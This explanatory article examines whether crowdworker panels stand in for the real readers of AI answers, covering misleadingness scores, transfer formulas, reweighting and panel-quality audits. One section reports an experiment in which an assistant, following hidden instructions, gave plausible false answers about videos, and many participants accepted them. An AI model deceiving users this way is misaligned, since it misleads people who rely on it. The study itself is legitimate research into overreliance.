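# How well crowdworker panels represent the people who receive AI outputs

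## What a crowdworker panel measures

Crowdworkers are people who complete short tasks online for pay, through platforms such as Prolific and CloudResearch Connect. Some tasks are jobs for companies, such as tagging photos or transcribing speech, and others are surveys and experiments. A panel is the group of crowdworkers who take part in a given study, or the wider pool that a platform draws them from.

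Researchers use crowdworker panels to study how people respond to answers from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They show crowdworkers an answer and record what the crowdworkers then believe or decide. A receiver is anyone who reads an AI output and may change a belief because of it. The crowdworkers in these studies are receivers, but they are rarely the target users. Target users are the people who read such answers in real use or whom the maker had in mind, such as patients, students, or doctors checking a dose.

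The difference between crowdworkers and the people who receive AI outputs matters a good deal when an answer misleads without containing an error. Suppose a woman with slightly raised blood pressure asks a chatbot about a new drug and is told that the drug "halves the risk" of a stroke. The reply is true, because in the trials 2 in 1,000 people had a stroke without the drug and 1 in 1,000 had one with it. But a reader who does not know how rare strokes are among people like her may conclude that the drug prevents strokes in hundreds of people per thousand, and may accept side effects that she would otherwise refuse. Fact-checking the reply would not reveal this misunderstanding, so researchers have to ask readers what they believe after reading it, and crowdworkers are the easiest readers to find.

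### How the platforms recruit, screen and pay

Amazon launched Mechanical Turk (MTurk), the best known platform, in 2005. At its peak it connected more than 500,000 workers with tasks, typically for a few cents each, according to TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk* (2026). The person posting a task set the price, and workers were paid once that person approved the work or a time limit for approval ran out. Amazon's *Pricing* lists a fee of 20% on top of the pay, plus another 20% for tasks assigned to ten or more workers, which would include almost any experiment. MTurk closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026), so findings from its workers describe a panel that researchers can no longer recruit through the same channel.

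Prolific, founded in 2014, is more selective about whom it admits. It reports that people find it mainly through word of mouth and social media. They then join a waitlist, which is ordered by the demographic groups and expertise researchers currently want, so some applicants wait hours and others months. Prolific's *Methodological justification pack* reports that 13% of waitlist applicants receive an invitation and 55% of those pass onboarding, so about 7% of applicants get through. Each of them has to take a live video selfie and show a government identity document. Prolific's *Participant vetting and identifiers* describes more than 110 further checks on response quality, including checks for text written by a language model.

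Researchers on Prolific must offer at least £6 or $8 an hour, and Prolific recommends £9 or $12. They set a fixed reward based on how long they estimate the study will take, so a participant who finishes early receives the same amount as one who takes longer. Under specific conditions, researchers may refuse to pay participants who fail attention checks or finish exceptionally fast.

CloudResearch Connect opened in 2022. It admits only adults in the United States and recruits them through online ads and personal recommendations. CloudResearch says participants earn an average of $10 an hour, and it charges academic researchers a 25% fee. At those rates, a 15-minute study with 500 participants costs about $1,560, and the company expects to recruit them within one to two hours. Recruiting 500 patients with high blood pressure through clinics would take far longer.

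Crowdworker panels appeal to researchers because of their low cost, their speed, and the ease of random assignment. Software can send each new arrival to a version of an answer at random, so that the groups differ on average only in what they read, and any sizeable difference in their later beliefs is an effect of the answer. Random assignment differs from random sampling, in which researchers draw participants by chance from the population they want to describe. A panel study normally has only random assignment, so researchers can establish that the drug answer misled these crowdworkers, but not whether it would mislead patients.

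### Two scores for a misleading answer

To put a number on the drug answer, a researcher can ask each receiver: "Out of 1,000 people who take this drug, how many does it save from a stroke?" The correct reply is 1. The raw misleadingness score is the average distance between receivers' beliefs after reading and the truth. With *n* receivers, beliefs *b*₁ to *b*ₙ and truth *t*, it is

R = (|*b*₁ − *t*| + … + |*b*ₙ − *t*|) / *n*

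Some of that distance is error that receivers had before they read the answer. People who know nothing about the drug will guess badly whatever they read. The controlled misleadingness score removes this part. The researcher randomly assigns a second group to read either nothing or a neutral answer, such as "The drug is a tablet to take once a day," and subtracts that group's raw score from the first group's. The example below shows the calculation with five invented receivers in each group.

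| Group | Beliefs (strokes prevented per 1,000) | Distances from the truth | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read "halves the risk" | 1, 5, 20, 100, 500 | 0, 4, 19, 99, 499 | 124.2 |
| Read the neutral answer | 2, 10, 20, 50, 100 | 1, 9, 19, 49, 99 | 35.4 |

The controlled score is 124.2 − 35.4 = 88.8. It can fall below zero. If a third group read that the drug lowers the risk from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, and all five people replied "1", their raw score would be 0 and their controlled score −35.4, because the answer they read brought them closer to the truth than they would otherwise have been.

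Both scores are averages, so a few people can dominate them. The receiver who believed 500 contributes almost 100 of the 124.2 points. The median distance is 19 in both groups, so a researcher who compared medians would conclude that the answer did no harm. Either measure is defensible. The average gives weight to the few people whom an answer misleads badly, who are often the main concern, but it gives the same weight to someone who typed 500 without reading.

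### Trust ratings and overreliance

Many studies of AI answers measure things like trust or overreliance rather than how far people's beliefs are from the truth. A common way to measure trust is to ask people to rate, for example on a seven-point scale, how much they agree that the system is reliable. Overreliance means accepting an AI answer that is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026) review these measures in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, treating trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. They argue that high trust does not show whether a person can tell good advice from bad, since people may trust a system because it agrees with them.

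Neither trust ratings nor measures of reliance would detect the problem with the drug answer. A receiver who rates her trust in the chatbot six out of seven may believe that the drug prevents 1 stroke per 1,000 people, or that it prevents 500. A study of reliance would count her as having used the AI appropriately because the statement she accepts is correct, even if her belief about the drug is wrong by a factor of 500.

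Crowdworkers' ratings of an answer can fail to reflect whether it is correct. In an experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 320 Prolific participants, 308 of whom were kept in the analysis, answered hard factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional language model. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right and whether it came with an explanation or with links to sources. When Theta gave an explanation but no sources, participants rated its justification 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Adding an explanation to a wrong answer raised participants' confidence from 4.92 to 5.47 out of 7, while the share who ended up with the correct answer fell from 21.8% to 17.2%.

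Those last percentages can be converted to raw scores by counting a right belief as distance 0 and a wrong one as distance 1, since each question had two possible answers. Theta's wrong answers then score about 0.78 without an explanation and 0.83 with one. The controlled score can't be calculated, because every participant saw an answer from Theta on every question. Kim and colleagues had earlier tried the questions on 50 people without help and kept those that fewer than half got right. But people were not randomly assigned to the pilot or the main study, so subtracting one score from the other would not isolate the effect of Theta's answers.

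### An experiment with a deceiving assistant

In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) included a group without AI. They recruited 1,026 fluent English speakers in the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific, at $16.28 an hour, and analysed the 917 who finished the study and passed an attention check. Each participant completed three rounds in random order, on the 2025 Louvre robbery, the history of the Olympics and the loss of the Titan submersible. Each round had three news videos and three questions about them. Participants typed their answers, 8,253 in all, and rated their confidence in each from 1 to 5.

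The researchers randomly assigned participants to short videos (under a minute) or long ones (one to five minutes), and to one of three conditions. Some had only the videos. Some also had a helpful assistant, built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, that could process the videos and answer questions about them. The rest had an assistant that worked normally for two rounds and then, following hidden instructions, gave plausible false answers in the third, when it was wrong about nine times in ten. Participants with an assistant could watch the videos, ask questions or do both.

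Participants with the deceiving assistant got about 20% of questions right when they had not watched the part of the video that contained the answer. That was 29 percentage points below the videos-only group for short videos and 32 points below for long ones. Among those who had watched the relevant part, the gap was 9 points for short videos and 5 for long ones. Average confidence stayed near 4.5 out of 5 whatever help participants had. A minority checked what the assistant told them. In the third round with short videos, participants asked the assistant and then watched the relevant segment for 15.7% of answers if they had the deceiving assistant and 7.9% if they had the helpful one.

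The gaps of 29 and 32 points warrant some caution. Assistants were assigned at random, but participants chose whether to watch the videos, and many more skipped them when they had an assistant to ask. The non-watchers in the two groups may therefore be different kinds of people. In a regression that compared the groups without splitting them by watching, the deceiving assistant still had the largest negative effect on accuracy of any factor, so the overall finding does not depend on that split.

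Because the assistant stated falsehoods, the experiment measures overreliance after two rounds of good service. The result would not transfer directly to the drug answer, because a participant could discover the lie by checking the assistant against the video, while a patient who looked up the drug trial would find that the risk had halved, as the answer said.

Møller and colleagues also doubt how well their participants represent other people. They write that crowdworkers are familiar with technology and may be more willing than the general population to rely on AI to complete a task, and that some may have consulted outside language models against the platform's rules. Greater willingness to rely on AI would make the measured overreliance too high for the wider public, although it could be too low if participants got the right answer from another chatbot.

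Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance on AI, of which 20 used lay people or crowdworkers, with an average of about 309 participants. In 45% of the studies, the task had nothing to do with the participants' expertise. Half of the 22 acknowledged the limits of using lay participants or unrelated tasks. The review covers only peer-reviewed experiments that measured reliance by behaviour, and it does not separate crowdworkers from other lay people. Lay participants are appropriate when the target users are the general public. The unrelated tasks are harder to justify, because almost nobody outside a study asks an AI for help with a decision they know nothing about and have no interest in.

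### Where panels and target users differ

Four differences between crowdworkers and target users can affect the two scores. The first is attention. The woman with raised blood pressure might read the drug answer three times, or glance at it in the queue at the pharmacy. A crowdworker reads it because the task requires it and an attention check may follow. It is hard to say in general which of them reads more closely. Panels contain some inattentive respondents, whose answers do not depend on what the study showed them, and this can make the difference between the study's groups harder to detect.

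The difference in incentives is clearer. The patient lives with the results of her decision, while the crowdworker receives a fixed reward, so every minute she spends working out what "halves the risk" means lowers her hourly pay unless the researcher adds a bonus for accuracy. Incentives also vary among crowdworkers. CloudResearch maintains that most participants see online surveys as paid leisure, but Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, writes that she and many others relied on MTurk as a full-time job. Workers who need the income have more reason to hurry, but also more reason to fear having their submissions rejected.

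Prior knowledge is an effect modifier, a trait of receivers that changes how much an answer misleads them. A pharmacist who knows that only 2 in 1,000 such patients have a stroke also knows that no drug can prevent more than 2 strokes per 1,000. Her belief can be off by at most 1, whichever answer she reads, so the controlled score among pharmacists like her must lie between −1 and 1, compared with 88.8 among the invented receivers above. A finding is unlikely to transfer between groups that differ widely in an effect modifier.

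The last difference is in how people use AI. Regular chatbot users may have learned to ask "half of what?", or they may be used to accepting the first reply. During a study, an AI-assisted respondent, a human participant who consults a language model while doing the task, might paste in the drug answer and get back 1 in 1,000. Her reply would then count as evidence that the answer does not mislead. Patients can do the same at home, and if they do it as often as crowdworkers, the panel's result may still be about right. But the answers of an AI agent respondent, a program built on a language model that completes the study in a person's place, do not report what any patient or crowdworker believes.

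## When a finding should carry over to other receivers

Whether the differences between crowdworkers and target users matter depends on who the target users are, so a researcher has to name them before asking whether a finding transfers. American advertising law works this way. Under its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) normally judges whether a claim is deceptive by how a reasonable consumer would understand it. If the seller aims the claim at a particular group, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that group instead. It judges an advertisement aimed at terminally ill people by its effect on them, because they may be especially susceptible to exaggerated promises of a cure, and it judges a prescription drug advertisement aimed at doctors in light of what doctors know.

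By this standard, "the drug halves the risk" could be deceptive on a website for patients and acceptable in a journal for cardiologists. The FTC also holds that a seller can deceive by leaving something out, even if every statement is true. It accepts surveys as evidence of what consumers understood, but a survey of the general public would be poor evidence of what cardiologists understood.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a similar first step for experiments on AI. Researchers should define whether the target population consists of novices or experts, whether they are used to AI, what the task is and where they do it. A single study is then evidence about one such combination of people, task and setting. But many AI answers reach more than one kind of reader. A chatbot may give the same reply to a patient, her daughter and her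 pharmacist, and a score for its target users has to account for how many of each there are.

### The transfer formula

The expected score in a target group is an average over the types of people in it:

M_T = Σ *m*(*x*) · *p*_T(*x*)

Here *x* is a type of receiver, defined by one trait, such as "less numerate", or several, such as "less numerate, over 60 and new to chatbots". The term *m*(*x*) is the average score among receivers of that type, *p*_T(*x*) is their share of the target group, and Σ adds up the products over all types. The formula works for both the raw and the controlled score but not for medians, because the median of a mixed group is generally not a weighted average of its subgroups' medians.

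For example, suppose a tablet prevents half of all first gout attacks. Researchers ask receivers whether it prevents a tenth, a half or nine tenths, and count a right belief as distance 0 and a wrong one as distance 1. The controlled score is the increase in the share of receivers with a wrong belief. Answer A is "Over five years, 20 in 100 people have a first attack without the tablet and 10 in 100 with it." Some less numerate receivers see a drop of 10 in 100 and choose "a tenth". Suppose A's controlled score is 0.30 among less numerate receivers and 0.05 among more numerate ones.

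In a panel where 80% of members are in the more numerate group, A scores 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10. If 70% of the target users are in the less numerate group, A scores 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.225 among target users, more than twice its panel score.

*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) uses the same formula to apply the results of a medical trial in Los Angeles to New York, where people are older on average. Pearl and Bareinboim note that demographers have made such adjustments for about a century, and ask what makes them valid. They think researchers prefer listing "threats" to generalization over stating the assumptions that would justify it, partly because an explicit assumption invites criticism. The familiar sentence "our participants may not represent patients" is a threat in this sense, and readers can't tell from it which differences matter or how much.

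### When the formula holds

The formula's first assumption is that *m*(*x*) is the same in both groups. For example, answer A must mislead less numerate crowdworkers and less numerate patients to the same degree on average. This assumption can fail when researchers sort people by a stand-in for the trait that matters. Suppose they recorded only whether receivers have a degree. Perhaps 90% of graduates in the panel are more numerate, but only 60% of graduates among the target users are, perhaps because they left university decades ago. A would then score 0.075 among graduates in the panel and 0.15 among graduates in the target group, but the formula would use 0.075 for both.

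Pearl and Bareinboim make this point by replacing age in their example with language skill, which is correlated with age but does not itself affect the treatment or its outcome. If the two cities have the same ages and New Yorkers simply acquire the skill earlier, the Los Angeles result applies to New York without adjustment, and adjusting for skill would introduce an error. If language skill develops the same way in both cities but New Yorkers are older, some adjustment may be necessary. When nobody has measured age, the recorded data fit both explanations, so deciding whether to adjust requires knowing how the difference in skill came about.

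They propose making that knowledge explicit in a selection diagram, in which the researcher draws arrows from causes to effects and adds a marker wherever the two groups might differ. For answer A, a marker on numeracy alone is not a problem, because the formula allows for different shares of each type. A marker on belief would mean that patients might respond differently from equally numerate crowdworkers, for instance because they badly want the tablet to work. A researcher who leaves that marker out is assuming that the two groups would respond alike, and should be able to defend that assumption.

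Researchers should also sort receivers by traits that the answer cannot change, such as numeracy measured beforehand. Reading time is unsuitable because a confusing answer takes longer to read, so the answer partly determines who counts as a slow reader.

A panel can also lack a type of target user. If a tenth of the target users are cardiologists and the panel has none, *m*(cardiologist) is unknown. With raw scores between 0 and 1, the cardiologists could add anything from 0 to 0.10 to M_T. That may be tolerable, but if all the target users are cardiologists, the panel gives no information about M_T. Including one cardiologist among 500 crowdworkers would barely help, because one person's belief would then stand for those of all cardiologists. A researcher can sometimes fill the gap by reasoning, as with the pharmacist and the stroke drug, but the conclusion then rests on what pharmacists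 know rather than on what the panel did.

The task and setting must match as well. Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026), in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, separate traits that vary among the people at one site from conditions that everyone at a site shares. Following Egami and Hartman, they assign the first to X-validity and the second to C-validity (C for context). In a typical panel study, everyone is paid to read an on-screen answer to a question the researcher chose, whereas a patient asks her own question and can follow it up. Raees and Papangelis found that about a third of the experiments they reviewed simulated the AI instead of using a real system. Choosing different crowdworkers would not fix such a mismatch, because none of them would experience the conditions of real use.

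Recruiting more crowdworkers for a panel study would not show whether its finding carries over to other receivers. Boyarsky and colleagues illustrate this with experiments on microcredit, small loans to poor households, in which they used results from six countries to predict the effect on household revenue in Bosnia. Their model had nine terms for local conditions such as interest rates and loan sizes, but six countries give only five independent comparisons. Some combinations of those terms would therefore remain unknown even if researchers had measured the effect in each country perfectly. Adding borrowers makes each country's result more precise but doesn't add a comparison between countries. A single panel study is one site, so it offers no comparison between settings, however many participants it has.

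A second site helps less if several conditions change at once. Suppose another study lets people read the answer on a phone and also ask follow-up questions. Even if the participants are alike, the difference in scores between the two studies combines the effects of both changes, so a researcher can't predict the score for phone users who ask no follow-up questions. Boyarsky and colleagues suggest assuming a limit on how much each condition could matter and reporting the range of results those limits allow. In their two-site example, two conditions together raise an effect by 1.2 units. If neither can change it by more than 1 unit alone, each must account for between 0.2 and 1. They recommend adding the limits one at a time, so that readers can see which ones the conclusion depends on.

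### What weaker and stronger claims need

Modest claims don't require all of this. The most modest is that an answer misleads someone. Nobody can observe what the same receiver would have believed after a neutral answer, but if a type of receiver has a controlled score above zero by more than chance would explain, the answer must have moved some receivers of that type away from the truth. The claim carries over if the target users include people of that type, however few, and they respond to the answer in the same way.

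That claim is too weak for most purposes, since almost any sentence will mislead somebody. The FTC quotes an earlier decision that a seller is not liable when an "insignificant and unrepresentative segment" of the audience misunderstands, such as people who believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But it regards a material practice as deceptive if it misleads "a significant minority" of reasonable consumers. To apply that test to another audience, a researcher needs to know at least roughly what share of that audience would be misled.

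An answer misleads on average if its controlled score is above zero. If *m*(*x*) is above zero for every type of target user, the answer misleads any mixture of them on average. Answer A meets this condition because 0.30 and 0.05 are both positive, so a researcher could say that it misleads the target users on average without knowing how many of them are less numerate. If *m*(*x*) is positive for some types and negative for others, the average effect depends on each type's share of the group. For example, an answer that scores 0.20 among novices and −0.10 among specialists misleads on average if specialists make up less than two thirds of the group, and improves beliefs on average if they make up more.

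*Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication* (Slough and Tyson, 2025) distinguishes between an effect that keeps its sign in a new setting and one that keeps its exact size. The second condition implies the first, but an effect can keep its sign while becoming ten times as large. Many theories predict only the direction of an effect, and agreement in sign is enough to test them.

### How a ranking can reverse

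Developers often want to know which of two answers misleads less, so that they can use it. Suppose the alternative to A is answer B: "Over five years, 20 in 100 people have a first attack without the tablet. With it, 2 in 100 have one each year. It prevents a good part of attacks, but far from all." Some of the more numerate receivers compare 20 with 2 and conclude that the tablet prevents nine tenths of attacks, overlooking that 2 a year for five years makes 10. Less numerate receivers tend to skip the figures and rely on the last sentence. B scores 0.10 among the less numerate and 0.15 among the more numerate.

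| Receivers | Answer A | Answer B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less numerate | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| More numerate | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| Panel (20% less numerate, 80% more numerate) | 0.10 | 0.14 | −0.04 |
| Target users (70% less numerate, 30% more numerate) | 0.225 | 0.115 | 0.11 |

A developer relying on the panel would choose A, but A would leave about 11 more in every 100 target users with a wrong belief than B would. The panel's ranking therefore doesn't carry over to the target users. The finding that each answer misleads people on average does carry over, because it holds for both types of receiver.

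The reversal is possible only because A is worse for one type and B is worse for the other. The difference between A and B in any group is a weighted average of the differences within types, here 0.20 and −0.10. If both were positive, A would be worse in every group, whatever its mix of types. Even when the differences have opposite signs, the ranking may not reverse. A and B tie when exactly one third of receivers are less numerate, so the ranking holds if that share is above one third in both the panel and the target users, or below one third in both.

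A ranking of two answers can fail to carry over to other receivers even when a claim about one answer's average effect does, and the reverse can also happen. The claim that A misleads on average is itself a ranking of A above a neutral answer. Rankings between two real answers are often more fragile because each answer may confuse different people, while a neutral answer gives receivers little to misread. But if A scored exactly 0.10 above B for every type of receiver, A would rank higher in any group, even one in which both answers improved beliefs.

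Researchers can look for disagreement by comparing the answers within each type, if the panel has enough people of each. If 20% of a 300-person panel is less numerate, that group has only 60 people, or 30 for each answer. The margin of error on the difference between the two answers' scores could then be about 0.25, which is larger than the 0.20 difference the researchers are looking for. Recruiting equal numbers of both types would more than double the size of the smaller groups without adding participants. The neutral group isn't needed, because subtracting the same score from A and B leaves the gap between them unchanged.

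### Reweighting and the traits it misses

A claim that an answer misleads target users by a stated amount requires the most information. The researcher must know the size of *m*(*x*) for each type, rather than just its sign, and the share of each type in the target group. Slough and Tyson show that two studies must make the same comparison and use the same measure before researchers can learn anything about differences between settings from differences in the results. If one team compares people who read the answer with people who read a neutral one, and another compares them with people who read nothing, their results may differ even if crowdworkers and patients respond identically. Adding more studies with mismatched designs makes the problem worse.

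With good measurements, researchers can estimate the amount by reweighting the panel. They divide each type's share among the target users by its share in the panel, and count each participant that many times. For the gout tablet, a less numerate crowdworker gets a weight of 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5, and a more numerate one gets 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. In a panel of 1,000, the 200 less numerate people count as 700 and the other 800 as 300. A's weighted score is 0.225, the same as the formula gave. The researchers need to know the target users' numeracy, perhaps from a clinic survey, but they don't have to show those users the answer. With many traits, counting every combination is impractical, so researchers usually estimate the probability that a person with given traits is in the panel rather than the target group, and derive the weight from that.

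Reweighting reduces precision because the result depends heavily on a few people. A standard approximation of the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is about 390, so the 1,000 crowdworkers give roughly as much precision as 390 equally weighted participants.

The more serious limitation is that nobody can weight by a trait they did not measure. Asiaee, Pal and Huling (2026), in *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials*, express the resulting error as a product:

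error = (how strongly the trait changes the effect) × (how much its average differs between the groups)

The second factor is the difference that remains after weighting. Suppose answer A's score is 0.20 higher among people who worry about their health than among equally numerate people who don't. If 10% of crowdworkers and 60% of target users worry about their health at each level of numeracy, the reweighted score is too low by 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10. The true score among target users would be 0.325 instead of 0.225.

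If either factor is zero, so is the error. The common objection that crowdworkers are younger or better educated than other people therefore matters only if age or education also changes how much the answer misleads. A panel that matches the population on age, sex and education may still be the wrong panel. *Signed, Sealed,... Confused* (2025), a study of how well people understand policy documents, notes that Prolific workers differ from the general population in their knowledge of security and privacy. For an answer about whether an app's data practices are safe, that knowledge could matter more than age, and weighting by demographics alone could easily fail to correct for the difference.

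Researchers cannot measure the error from a trait they did not record, but Asiaee and colleagues suggest using the measured traits as a benchmark for how large it might be. Numeracy changes A's score by 0.25, and the share of numerate people differs by 0.50 between the panel and the target users, so numeracy accounts for a shift of 0.125. An unmeasured trait of equal strength and imbalance could move A's score among the target users to between 0.10 and 0.35. It could also reverse the ranking of A and B. Numeracy shifts the gap between them by 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15, and a hidden trait with an equal effect in the opposite direction would change the gap from 0.11 to −0.04. Someone who knows the patients would need to judge whether such a trait is plausible.

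There is evidence that people's measured traits often leave much of the difference in results between sites unexplained. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, analysed 680 studies from two projects in which laboratories at 65 sites repeated the same experiments in psychology and related fields. They predicted the results at one site from those at another, adjusting for traits such as age, gender, education, income and political views, but the true results fell outside the predicted ranges too often. They also cite work by Lu and colleagues on welfare-to-work programmes, where differences in participants' measured traits explained less than 10% of the discrepancies between sites.

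Jin and colleagues found a partial remedy. On a standard scale, the difference that remained after adjustment was often smaller than the difference in measured traits, so researchers could use the measured difference to estimate how much wider the predicted range should be. But the laboratories in these projects were trying to copy one another, and Jin and colleagues caution that the pattern may not hold when recruitment changes, for example from university students to middle-aged people. Going from a crowdworker panel to patients in a clinic is a change of that kind, so a researcher who relied on the remedy there would need further evidence, ideally from showing the same answer to both groups.

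## Audits of who is in the panels and how carefully they answer

To use the transfer formula, a researcher has to know what share of a panel each type of person makes up. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, put Prolific's active pool at 101,954 people in the United States, 53,504 in the United Kingdom and 12,785 in Canada.

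A study reaches only the members who respond before its places fill up. Sehgal and colleagues offered a survey to all three countries without quotas, and 71% of the 2,500 people who took it lived in the UK, which has about 32% of the combined pool. This was partly because the survey opened during the British morning. Within each country, respondents resembled the active pool fairly closely on most of the traits Prolific records, such as age, sex, education and employment. They differed more in experience, and people with under 100 approved submissions were underrepresented.

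### Familiarity with AI and with studies

In a follow-up survey of 500 of these respondents, 63% said they used ChatGPT at least once a week and 32% at least once a day. An answer that misleads only people who are new to chatbots would therefore get a low score from such a panel. Some researchers deliberately recruit people with AI experience. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) recruited 424 participants from Prolific's "AI taskers", a group with experience in testing and evaluating models. Such a group suits a study of professional fact-checkers better than a study of patients.

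Many panel members also know a lot about experiments. Sehgal and colleagues obtained the Prolific records of 408 weekly ChatGPT users, who had started 712,930 tasks in the observable period, or about 1,750 each. The typical member has probably done fewer, because the researchers selected experienced workers and counted abandoned tasks. But someone who has taken part in hundreds of studies may suspect a trick where a patient would not, which could lower the misleadingness score. An older comparison, *Online panels in social science research*, provides some evidence for this. Members of Prime Panels, a CloudResearch service, had seen fewer classic experiments than MTurk workers and showed larger effects, but only after the researchers removed people who failed a screening task.

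### What quotas fix and what they leave open

Researchers can ask a platform to fill quotas so that a sample matches the population on chosen traits. For *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) recruited 4,927 Americans through Prolific, aiming to match US adults on age, gender and ethnicity. In spring 2024 they showed each participant nine answers written by Google's AI, on subjects such as gun control and adult vaccines. Some participants saw the text labelled as an ordinary search result, while others saw the same text labelled as AI-generated, with or without additions such as references. All participants rated how much they trusted each answer.

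| Trait | Li and Aral's panel | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 49.0% | 51.2% |
| Aged 25–34 | 24.5% | 17.5% |
| Aged 65 or older | 8.9% | 22.0% |
| Black | 13.4% | 14.2% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 12.4% | 18.7% |
| College degree (two-year or higher) | 66.4% | not given |
| Democrat or leaning Democratic | 57.7% | not given |
| Republican or leaning Republican | 23.7% | not given |
| Has used generative AI | 85.0% | not given |

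The sample was close to the population on gender but not on age, because Prolific struggled to find enough older people for such a large study. Reweighting would count each participant over 65 about two and a half times, which works only if these participants respond to AI answers as other people their age do. They are probably more at ease with computers than most people their age, since they signed up for online studies and verified their identity with a video selfie. Li and Aral did not measure digital skill directly, although they recorded that 16% of all participants worked in technology.

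Several traits that lack population figures affected the results. Participants who had a college degree, worked in technology or often used AI trusted AI answers more than others did. References raised trust, even when the researchers had replaced them with broken or invented ones, and the effect was largest among people without a degree. If the public has a smaller share of graduates than the panel, references should affect the public more than the panel's average suggests. But references also affected Democrats more than Republicans. Democrats outnumber Republicans by more than two to one in the panel, so the effect should be smaller in a more evenly divided population. These two imbalances bias the estimate in opposite directions, and quotas for age, gender and ethnicity do not necessarily correct either. Li and Aral measured trust rather than beliefs, but their results suggest that education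 and politics can change the size of an effect.

Li and Aral describe their sample as representative, but the American Association for Public Opinion Research advises against using that word for samples of volunteers, as Langer (2026), who runs a survey firm, reminded its annual conference. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* gives one reason for caution. Pew tested six surveys of 29,937 US adults in 2021 against 28 benchmarks from government data, on topics such as voting and health. The three samples of volunteers were about half as accurate as the three recruited by random selection. Pew did not name the companies that supplied the samples, so its figure may not apply to Prolific or Connect.

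*Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* (2026) compared nine sources by giving the same survey to 13,053 people. According to a published summary, Lucid and Forthright, which rely on demographic quotas, came closest to a leading academic election survey in both demographics and attitudes. But their respondents did worse on measures of attention, effort and honesty than those on Prolific and Connect. About 70% of Lucid and Forthright respondents answered on phones, compared with under 10% elsewhere, which may explain part of the difference. Researchers may therefore have to choose between a more representative panel and a more attentive one.

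The survey also included two well-known experiments. In one, people respond differently to spending on "welfare" and spending on "the poor". The average effect appeared in every sample, but differences by party, race and age appeared only in the more representative ones, and weighting the other samples did not reveal them. This is a problem for the transfer formula, which needs accurate panel estimates of how much each type of person responds. The other experiment describes the same outcomes as lives saved or lives lost. Its effect appeared in all nine samples, with no demographic differences. "Halves the risk" also changes the wording but not the facts, so there is some reason to hope that findings about it would carry over, although numeracy could still matter.

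### Comparisons of data quality

Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, in *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (2023), found that participants on Prolific and CloudResearch passed attention checks more often than undergraduates or participants on MTurk or Qualtrics. Celebi, Exley and colleagues, in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (2026), compared online participants with AI agents and with people in a laboratory. They also found large differences between online sources, with high-quality data on some platforms but not on others.

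Cuskley and Sulik (2024) recommend recruiting in two stages. A broad first study identifies careful respondents, and researchers then invite only those people to the main study. They report that, in their experience, combining this method with a commercial filtering service cuts the share of unusable MTurk participants by about a factor of ten. It also narrows the panel, since everyone in the main study has already shown that they follow instructions and return when asked.

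In a June draft of *Data Quality of Online and Laboratory Participant Pools*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) aim for about 200 completed responses from each pool in each round and describe their values as approximate. With 200 people, a failure rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so small differences between pools could be due to chance. The researchers also grade each pool as higher, middle or lower relative to the others that year, so a pool could drop a grade because other pools improved, even if its own participants were as careful as before.

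*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) found that the type of platform affected data quality several times as much as AI agents or AI help did. However, Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* notes that two of the paper's authors work for Prolific.

The worst results come from MTurk. CloudResearch assessed about 165,000 MTurk workers and blocked about 65,000 for low-quality data (Hauser, Moss and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating CloudResearch’s Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality*). Kay (2025) gave participants 27 pairs of opposite statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who agree with one should disagree with the other. Answers to most pairs were negatively correlated on Connect and Prolific, but over 96% of the pairs were positively correlated on MTurk.

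Positive correlations mean that people who agreed with a statement also tended to agree with its opposite. Random clicking would have produced correlations near zero, so many of these people probably had a habit of agreeing or disagreeing with whatever they saw. Neither attention checks nor recruiting only workers with good reputations solved the problem.

### Fraudulent accounts with people behind them

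To find out who was behind such answers, CloudResearch co-founder Leib Litman and his colleagues studied MTurk respondents with a history of poor data, whom many researchers had taken for bots. The studies ran from 2018 to 2023 and were published in 2026. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, 96% of these respondents gave the Indian names when shown pictures of objects with different names in American and Indian English, such as eggplant and brinjal. They also said yes more often than no, perhaps to qualify for more studies, and guessed a lower height for Mount Everest after seeing a low number, as people generally do.

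Litman's team then met some of the respondents in video interviews, and found Facebook posts by people buying and selling MTurk accounts. His company sells fraud protection, so it has an interest in the subject, but a simple bot would be unlikely to produce all these results. Some workers also seem to coordinate. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), 20 of 49 MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none of 50 on Prolific.

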